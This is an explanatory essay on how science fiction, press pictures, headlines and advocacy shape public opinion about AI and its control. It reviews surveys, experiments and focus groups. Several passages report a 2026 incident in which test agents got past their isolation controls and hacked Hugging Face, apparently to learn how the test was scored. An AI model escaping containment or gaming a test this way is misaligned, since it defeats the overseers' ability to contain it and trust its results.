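The participants were deciding whether a human should stay in charge, so this study addressed AI control more directly than most surveys do. One piece of information about mistakes changed far more people's minds than the phrase "killer robots" had. Films may have contributed to the participants' low opinion of the autonomous drone's accuracy, but the researchers did not test this.

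### Science fiction viewers and support for AI

Science fiction viewers seem to be more enthusiastic than other people about AI in general. According to the University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors* (2020), 67 per cent of Americans who frequently watched science fiction wanted more done to develop AI, compared with 55 per cent of those who didn't watch it. Paul Brewer, one of the researchers, called this fascinating because science fiction films so often portray AI negatively.

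The same survey found another 12-point gap, between people who used voice assistants such as Siri or Alexa and people who didn't. Both gaps could exist because people who like technology are more likely to watch films about it, use voice assistants and approve of AI, without any of these causing the others.

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) analyzes this survey in more detail, so its results are not independent evidence. The survey reached 1,936 adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. The researchers measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing, funding and banning it. They compared viewers with non-viewers who were similar in education, income, gender, politics, interest in technology news and other traits.

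After these adjustments, each step up in how often people watched science fiction was associated with only 0.04 points more support, which was not statistically significant. Viewing also did not predict whether people's support changed over the six months. Science fiction fans' enthusiasm therefore seems to come mostly from the kind of people they are.

Brewer and colleagues did find that viewing mattered in combination with other habits. Let *n* be how often someone follows technology news and *t* how often they talk about technology with other people, each from 0 (rarely) to 3 (nearly every day). Among people who supported AI equally at the start, each step up in science fiction viewing changed their later support by

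*s* = 0.02 + 0.06*n* − 0.09*t*.

Viewing has the same four steps, so the predicted difference between someone who watches nearly every day and someone who rarely watches is 3*s*.

| Follows technology news | Talks about technology | Predicted difference in support |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely | Rarely | +0.06 |
| Nearly every day | Rarely | +0.60 |
| Rarely | Nearly every day | −0.75 |
| Nearly every day | Nearly every day | −0.21 |

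Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which was mostly favourable, made the friendly AIs in fiction seem more plausible and the menacing ones less so. Conversation may have had the opposite effect because people prefer talking about the menacing ones. Both ideas are reasonable, but the data don't show what anyone talked about. The table also makes these combinations look more important than they are, because it describes people with extreme habits. For someone with average habits, *s* is about 0.01. All the combinations together explained less than one percentage point of the variation in support.

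The researchers also asked people what first came to mind when they thought of AI. About 11 per cent mentioned science fiction, including 35 people who named the Terminator or Skynet. Only 56 people, or about 3 per cent, thought of AI taking over or ending the world. Those who mentioned science fiction supported AI about as much as everyone else, which fits the earlier British finding that people often use film titles as shorthand.

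### Immersion and realism

More recent work has looked at how absorbed viewers are as well as how much they watch. In February 2024, researchers surveyed 1,015 American adults about two technologies that exist only in fiction: uploading a human mind to a computer and making other planets habitable. Each step up in science fiction viewing was associated with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading and 0.16 points more for making planets habitable, on a scale from 0 to 4.

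Mind uploading often goes badly in fiction. In one episode of *Black Mirror*, a man imprisons uploaded minds as his servants. If such stories increase support for uploading, it may be because they make the technology familiar or exciting, even when it does harm in the plot. But people who already like the idea of uploading their minds may watch more science fiction. Since the researchers questioned everyone only once, they could not tell whether the viewing or the support came first.

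People who said they became immersed in science fiction were more likely to support changing planets, but immersion had no clear link with support for mind uploading. They were also more likely to think that both technologies would arrive. These results are weaker evidence than an experiment on narrative transportation would be, because the researchers asked about immersion in science fiction generally. They also gave people who rarely watched science fiction an immersion score of zero, so the score partly measured how often people watched it.

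Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, asked whether people who learn about AI from entertainment expect it to behave as it does on screen. In spring 2020 they surveyed 1,222 Americans, and 228 of them thought AI could take over the world. People who named entertainment as a source of information were no more likely to think so than other respondents.

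Believing that entertainment portrays AI realistically seemed to matter more. Among people who believed this, 24 per cent (108 of 455) thought AI could take over the world, compared with 19 per cent (33 of 175) of those who thought the portrayals unrealistic. Nader and colleagues report this as "1.3 times more likely", with a *p* value of 0.005. A standard test comparing only these two groups gives a *p* value of about 0.19, which is too high to exclude chance. The published value may come from a test that also included the many people who had no opinion about realism.

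Among people who were either optimistic or pessimistic about AI, 83 per cent of those who found the portrayals realistic were optimistic, compared with 64 per cent of those who found them unrealistic. Nader and colleagues describe the first group as 2.8 times more likely to be optimistic, but that figure compares odds, and the difference between the percentages is much smaller. People can evidently find the films realistic without expecting the worst. Views of AI could also affect how realistic the films seem, since someone who already expects a machine takeover will probably find *The Terminator* more realistic.

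Nader and colleagues also showed clips from *Terminator 2* to small discussion groups of students and university staff. Only one participant thought an AI doomsday was realistic. That participant's scenario, unlike the film's, involved an AI that was brilliant in one way and stupid in another, and that destroyed the world by accident while trying to improve some product.

### Eight familiar stories about AI

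In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain about eight common stories of what AI might do. Those who had heard of AI said whether they knew each story from the media or conversation, how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was.

| Story | Had heard it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rely too much on machines, which replace them | 55% | 51% | 35% |
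| Daily life becomes easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Smarter weapons strengthen the military | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| People prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Medicine lets people live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| People become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

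The better-known stories also tended to seem more likely, with a correlation of about *r* = 0.82 between the first and last columns across the eight stories. Hearing a story may make it more believable, but people also talk more about things they already expect. Eight stories are too few to show why the two are correlated, and the question about familiarity didn't separate films from news or gossip.

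Cave and colleagues label the third story "Uprising", but the statement people read was that computers might become "more powerful than us", with no mention of a revolt. Someone could agree with that because computers are better at chess, so the 30 per cent who thought it likely were not necessarily expecting a revolt.

In the same survey, about 62 per cent of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some said that companies would go ahead regardless, others that politicians never listen, and one asked, "Who is going to ask me?" Their sense of powerlessness was unrelated to which of the stories they had heard. They were worried about who controls the developers, which an off switch would not address.

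Cave and colleagues found that only 14 people mentioned fiction when describing AI. They say this is too few to support conclusions, and they did not test whether fiction had influenced anyone.

British opinion was still gloomy in 2026. In a survey that Euronews (2026) reported in May, about four in ten people said AI had more disadvantages than advantages. Bobby Duffy of King's College London, who co-wrote the survey, said there was more fear than excitement, and that the fear was mostly about jobs and young people's prospects. The questions differed too much from those asked in 2019 to show whether opinion had changed. Concern about entry-level jobs has an obvious source in people's own lives, so there is little reason to attribute it to films about killer robots.

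### Experiments with stories

To measure a story's effect, researchers have to choose at random who gets it. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch one of two full-length films. The 29 students in one group saw *Robot & Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with failing memory befriends his care robot. The other 27 saw *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about a man who says he is building a time machine. The two groups were equally absorbed, so a difference in their later answers was unlikely to come from one film being more gripping.

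The robot film gave students a much clearer idea of what a care robot might do. Their scores were 1.00 point higher on a five-point scale, and still 0.97 points higher about two weeks later. Few studies of fiction retest viewers later, so this is useful evidence that a film can have a lasting effect.

Understanding care robots didn't make the students significantly more willing to use one. The difference in willingness was 0.16 points, with a margin of error of roughly half a point either way. Appel and colleagues nevertheless argue that the film had an indirect effect. It gave students a clearer idea of care robots, students with a clearer idea felt that such robots fitted their own values, and those students were more willing to use one. Multiplying the three steps gives the size of the effect:

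1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 ≈ 0.30.

Only the first number comes from random assignment. The other two are correlations between answers on the same questionnaire, and some of the questions were very similar. A student who says care robots fit her principles will naturally also say she could imagine using one.

The calculation also leaves out the film's other effects, which must have added up to about −0.17, since the total effect was 0.16, with 0.30 coming through this path and 0.03 direct. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a technology better can also put people off it. For example, a viewer who understands what a care robot does might not want to be washed by one.

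In the film, the robot ends up helping its owner commit burglaries, a good example of a machine serving its user at other people's expense. But the questionnaire was about care for the elderly and included no questions about control.

In three experiments reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) found that dystopian fiction made participants more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. They found no sign that the stories reduced people's trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it, although critics usually expect this effect.

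Jones and Paris did not study AI, but their results should caution researchers who do. If they had asked only about trust, they would have concluded that dystopian stories had no political effect. A robot story might similarly change what people think a machine, or its owner, has a right to do without changing their general support for AI.

### Why the results differ

Heavy viewers were more hostile to autonomous weapons but no more hostile to AI. These findings are compatible, since the same person might want AI to find new medicines but not to choose whom to bomb. The technologies in these studies range from weapons to mind uploading, and an effect on opinion about one of them is weak evidence about opinion on another.

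"Science fiction" is also a broad category. Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, points out that films and television vary widely in how they treat robots that kill, and that not all of them predict disaster. A survey that asks how often people watch science fiction can give the same score to a *Star Wars* fan and a *Terminator* fan. If one series makes its fans trust machines and the other makes its fans fear them, the average effect could be zero even though both have influenced people.

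Many of the tests involved very little fiction. Ticking film titles on a list involves no plot, characters or suspense. Pictures offer little more, and in an experiment by Brewer, Wilson and two colleagues, images of menacing film AIs had no effect on support for AI by themselves. These results are good evidence that a brief mention of a film rarely changes minds, but watching a two-hour film is a much stronger exposure. A reminder may also tell people who have known the Terminator since childhood little new.

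Another difficulty is that hardly any of the questions were about whether people think AI can be controlled. A person can support AI because she thinks engineers can stop it, or because she wants its benefits and accepts the risk that they can't, and she would get the same score either way. If a story persuaded her that off switches don't work, that would matter for AI oversight, but a survey about funding AI research might not detect the change.

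Apart from the 2024 survey and Duffy's, all the studies here with known dates used data collected before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Vicsek and Pintér's Budapest interviews suggest that fiction may have had more influence then. None of the studies covers the period after the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The missing Murderbot experiment

No published experiment appears to have given people a story about a sympathetic rogue machine, such as Murderbot, and then measured their beliefs about controlling AI. In 2026, Kutasov and colleagues tested thousands of stories about well-behaved AIs, but they tested them on a language model rather than on people.

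A suitable experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of three stories of equal length. The first could be the opening of *All Systems Red*. The second could keep the events as similar as possible but have Murderbot attack its clients. The third could have no machines.

Afterwards, the researchers could ask several separate questions:

- Could a company stop a real AI system that misbehaved?
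- Would removing a safety restriction from that system make it more dangerous?
- Is it wrong to restrict an AI system at all?
- Would the company notice if one of its safeguards had failed?

A single question about support for AI would not separate the beliefs a reader might take from Murderbot, such as that restraints are cruel or that companies are careless. The first belief could make her less favourable to oversight and the second more favourable, so if she held both, they could cancel out in her answer.

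The experiment would need far more people than Appel and colleagues had. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups requires about 15.7/*d*² people in each. Detecting a small effect of 0.2 would take roughly 390 people per group, or nearly 1,200 for the three stories. Appel and colleagues had fewer than 30 in each group, so they could reliably detect only a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

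The researchers should also repeat the questions a few weeks later. They should recruit people without mentioning science fiction, because otherwise many volunteers would be fans, who may already have firm opinions about Murderbot.

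## Science fiction in news, campaigns and policy debate

Many people know the plots of robot films without having watched them. Vicsek and Pintér point out that the images spread through stock photographs, memes and everyday conversation. Journalists, campaigners and officials also pass them on, usually only in part. For example, a picture of a Terminator above a news article conveys the menace without showing that generals gave Skynet control of the missiles.

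### Robots in press pictures

Critics of AI coverage complain that editors put pictures of humanoid robots above articles about software. One critic compares this to illustrating an article about apples with a photo of a pear.

Communication researchers tested the complaint on six German national newspapers and news magazines. They collected illustrated articles with AI in the headline or subtitle from 2019, and from November 2022 to October 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. They counted the people and things in the 818 images from these 589 articles.

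| Shown in the images | 2019 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 44% | 45% |
| Computers | 9% | 13% |
| Robots | 16% | 7% |
| Total people and things counted | 219 | 1,009 |

Most of the people pictured were the subjects of the articles, often scientists or managers. In the later period, only 8 per cent of articles on generative AI, the kind that produces text or pictures, were illustrated with a robot. Robots mostly appeared with articles on reinforcement learning, which engineers often use to train real robots. The complaint is therefore largely wrong for these six publications.

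Although the percentage fell, the number of robots rose from about 35 (16 per cent of 219 pictures) to 67, because the publications printed more than four times as many AI pictures. A regular reader would have seen about twice as many robots as before. In the later period, 97 per cent of the robots looked human, up from 80 per cent.

The results also apply only to the quality press. On the website AI Topics, robots were the most common kind of picture and became more common between 2015 and 2019. Robot pictures may also appear more often with certain subjects. *Robots and Code*, a case study of German news media, describes robots, androids and lines of code as typical of articles about the dangers AI might pose to humanity. If so, readers who see few robots overall still see them when they are deciding how much to worry about AI.

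German journalists also seem to have written about science fiction less than critics feared. *Everything, but hardly any science fiction* (2022), a factsheet from the research institute CAIS on the topics of German AI coverage, reports that science fiction rarely appeared.

### "Rogue" and "breakout"

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its AI had hacked Hugging Face. Five days later, the Associated Press published Kellman and Bahr's (2026) article *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*. They described a "rogue" system that had hacked another company "on its own", called the event a "breakout", and compared it to the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* learning to open a door. About halfway through, they added that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand".

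Other outlets reprinted the article but changed the summary or headline, which people read first. Kellman and Bahr had a subheading about why *The Terminator* feels more and more realistic. ABC7 Chicago's *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026), published the same day, had a summary in which Skynet itself "looks more and more realistic". The next day, Hürriyet Daily News in Turkey ran the article as *A rogue AI agent sparks Skynet fears*, without the original headline's cautious phrases "for some" and "so-called". Someone who saw only that headline would have missed the correction.

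"Rogue" is accurate in the broad sense, but many readers will take it to mean a rebellion. "Breakout" is partly accurate because the agents did get past the controls that isolated them, but it suggests they were trying to get free, when they were apparently trying to find out how a test was scored.

"On its own" is the most misleading of the three, because OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test and reduced their safeguards for it. ABC7 Chicago's photo caption attributes the claim to OpenAI, so journalists did not invent the phrase. A headline such as "OpenAI's agents hack company after test controls fail" would be just as short and would mention the company's role. Kellman and Bahr's opening has the opposite problem. They write that "OpenAI broke out of its test corral", which attributes the agents' escape to the company.

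The nickname "Skynet Day" refers to 22 July, the day after the announcement. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997, so the film gives an exact time for the loss of control. The real agents' behaviour developed over several days earlier in July, but the nickname gave it a single date. The journalists are partly excused because the investigators did not publish their account of some 1,200 agents until August.

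### Two experiments on framing

Counting robots or comparing headlines can't show whether either one changes a reader's mind. That takes an experiment.

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) report an experiment with 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group then read a sentence saying AI could improve lives and solve many problems. A second group read a "Pandora's box" sentence saying AI would disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

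The researchers also randomly assigned people to one of four picture groups. One group saw Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, another saw two friendly-looking real robots, and a third saw Skynet's logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. The fourth saw no picture. Combined with the four kinds of text, this made 16 groups of about 120 people each.

Support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the warning, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. Only the difference between the hopeful sentence and the warning was statistically significant. Neither sentence clearly changed support compared with no sentence, and the pictures had no clear effect by themselves.

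Some combinations of words and pictures did seem to matter. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the voice assistants with the hopeful sentence and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the film villains with the warning. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may have needed a sentence with a similar message to interpret a picture.

The gap of 0.48 points probably overstates the effect, because it compares the highest of 16 averages with the lowest. Even if the words and pictures had no effect, the highest and lowest averages of 16 groups this size would typically differ by about 0.3 points. The overall pattern was still stronger than chance would easily produce (*p* = 0.01), and the highest and lowest averages occurred where one would expect them. A picture of the Terminator above an article about AI ending humanity may therefore have a slightly larger effect than the same picture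 above an article about chatbots.

All the participants, including those who saw no sentence or picture, had read that people sometimes describe AI as computers "able to think for themselves". That description already resembles a film plot, so the comparison group was not entirely neutral.

A second experiment, in May 2024, used much longer texts. Researchers gave some Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits and others one of similar length on its risks. Both articles covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. A control group read only a definition of AI. The analysis included 829 people who read the article on benefits, 877 who read the one on risks and 1,330 in the control group. The table shows how each article's readers differed from the control group on scales from 1 to 7.

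| Belief | After the favourable article | After the critical article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Federal regulation of AI is important | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

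The two articles left their readers 0.91 points apart on whether the benefits outweigh the risks, which is 15 per cent of the scale. In the earlier experiment, the two sentences left people 0.18 points apart in their support for AI, less than 5 per cent of that scale. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but a full article seems to affect people's views considerably more than a sentence does.

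The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so its hasty participants stayed in, which may have made the groups slightly different. The researchers also asked their questions right after the reading, and the effect may have faded within days.

The critical article made readers much more pessimistic about AI but only slightly more supportive of regulation, perhaps because many already wanted it. The article dealt mainly with everyday harms, so the experiment can't show how a takeover story would have affected them. It did mention unfeeling robots, but the researchers could not separate the effect of that mention from the effect of the rest of the article.

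### Fiction in the campaign against autonomous weapons

Film robots have complicated the campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons from the beginning. In 2013, Greg McNeal of *Forbes* accused campaigners of scaremongering with Hollywood archetypes. Carpenter replied that opponents were using charges of "hyperbole" to discredit a careful coalition, which had to persuade governments, armies and the public to take seriously a subject that sounded far-fetched.

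*Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) draws on Carpenter's interviews with leading campaigners and her participation in key campaign events. It concludes that science fiction did more to help opposed groups talk to each other than to cause the campaigners' concern. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter had already described how this might work and asked for suggestions for what to call the effect. She wrote that a silly comparison can make an argument less tense, and that a shared joke reminds people who disagree about weapons that they like the same films.

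Interviews with campaigners have a weakness as evidence about what caused their concern. A campaigner accused of watching too many films has good reason to deny that a film inspired her, and she may not remember if one did. Carpenter's observations of people joking at meetings are better evidence for the other half of the conclusion, because she could see for herself whether the jokes eased the discussion.

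Carpenter also wrote that journalists and independent bloggers, rather than the campaign's own organisations, did most of the science fiction framing. The campaign did some too. In 2014 its coordinator, Mary Wareham, published pieces called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Carpenter's conversations with campaigners suggested that they had chosen the phrase "killer robots" mainly to interest the media, and that it had worked. The phrase did not measurably change public opinion in Carpenter and Young's survey, so it may have made the subject better known without making it more frightening.

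One reader of Carpenter's blog worried about the opposite effect, that a comic-book name would make the weapons easy to laugh off. But military officials use the same vocabulary. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the American military, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum". Kellman and Bahr explain that he meant machines might be able to make life-or-death decisions before people had agreed on the rules. The film title helped people remember this serious legal point.

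### The "sci-fi alibi"

In 2010 Jenny Kitzinger, who co-wrote the study of British focus groups, called arguments like McNeal's the "sci-fi alibi". She accused experts of blaming public worries on science fiction so that they could dismiss them. For example, an official might tell a woman who objects to face recognition in her local shops that she has seen too many films, without explaining what happens when the system mistakes her for a thief.

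The focus groups support part of this charge, since the people who objected to genetically modified crops could hardly name a story about them. But it is easier to show that experts misjudge the public than to show why. Some scientists may sincerely believe that films cause the fear, especially if a film is the first thing people mention to them.

Other scholars think science fiction does distort the debate. Vicsek and Pintér cite Isabella Hermann's 2023 criticism that stories about an AI developing a mind of its own distract from the risks of present-day AI. They also describe how Bory and colleagues, in 2025, distinguished "strong AI narratives", about superintelligence and a struggle for survival between humans and machines, from "weak AI narratives", about the systems people actually use. Bory and colleagues argue that the strong kind circulates too widely and could divert attention and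 resources from existing problems.

This argument and Kitzinger's can both be right. A woman may worry about face recognition for good reasons that have nothing to do with films, while her newspaper prefers to write about killer machines. But the claim that takeover plots crowd out present harms requires evidence that those harms get less attention because of the plots.

The evidence mostly suggests that decades of Terminator films have not distracted the general public from everyday concerns about AI, such as its effect on jobs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to move people to act, and messages about existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity, had the least in every demographic group. Science fiction plots could still crowd these subjects out of headlines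 or ministers' meetings, which the test didn't measure.

Vicsek and Pintér think their interviews support Bory and colleagues, because the bad futures that students described were overwhelmingly of the strong kind. But the students had been asked to describe a very bad future, so they had little reason to mention a biased hiring program.

Existing AI systems carried out the break-in at Hugging Face with no apparent plan to conquer anyone, which makes it hard to divide AI risks into distant fiction and present reality. Vicsek and Pintér warn that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble film plots. A developer could use the sci-fi alibi to avoid questions about containment as easily as questions about jobs.

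### Focus groups after the break-in

The research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on American focus groups just as news of the break-in was spreading. It used dial tests, in which people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports one round on 28 and 29 July and another on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

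In the first round, the script used warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with a simple account of the break-in. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that participants no longer dismissed future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

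Most of the participants had not heard of the break-in, though Kellman and Bahr had written weeks earlier, in July, that it "sent a chill around the world". Many were horrified to learn of it.

In the second round, participants started mentioning films and series, including *2001*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and *Star Trek*. The new script used the words "science fiction" and "Hollywood", which Engagious acknowledges may have prompted the references. Engagious could have tested whether the real break-in alone brings the films to mind by giving one group the account of it without those words.

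The persuasive effect is also uncertain. Engagious was looking for a story that would win support for safety rules, and the summary gives no scores or number of participants. The firm changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. Still, an actual event could well persuade people who distrust AI company executives.

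Support for specific rules did not depend on any of this. In the first round, participants supported all six proposals whether or not they feared a catastrophe:

- The US Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten its export controls on AI chips.
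- States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would have more say over data centres.

Of these, only the kill switch would fit easily in a film. Participants also supported testing and incident reports, which people who learned about AI control from films might be expected to find less interesting. However, they were responding to a list that Engagious had written, and might not have thought of incident reports themselves.

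Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to the general idea of more regulation, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them competently. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Her question about oversight is better than those raised in most robot films, because an off switch works only if the people responsible for it use it properly.

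### Polls on regulation

Larger surveys also show that most Americans want more regulation of AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) describes a survey of 1,330 adult citizens conducted between 17 February and 20 March 2026. Sixty-five per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26 per cent about the right amount, and 8 per cent too much. Most Democrats (77 per cent), independents (72 per cent) and Republicans (53 per cent) thought it had done too little.

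People who were more pessimistic about AI were more likely to want regulation. Of those who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative, 83 per cent thought the government had done too little. So did 57 per cent of those who expected equally good and bad effects, and 43 per cent of those who expected a very positive effect. Fear may well increase the demand for regulation, but many people who aren't afraid want it too, as Engagious also found.

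IFS's *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports that most of the almost 6,200 Americans it surveyed support strong measures to regulate AI. The sample included a national group but concentrated on six states, five of them Republican-leaning. However, University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that adults have mixed views about AI's implications.

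Annenberg and IFS both surveyed people before the break-in, so it can't explain their results. ChatGPT's release in 2022 can't fully explain the demand for regulation either. The University of Delaware's *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence* reports that a majority of Americans already favoured regulating AI in March 2020, when most also supported developing it.

People who want more regulation may have very different concerns. In the Annenberg survey, 49 per cent opposed new data centres in their area, and 41 per cent of those with jobs worried about losing work or hours to AI. Someone with either concern could answer that the government has done too little without having considered whether a company can switch off its own AI.
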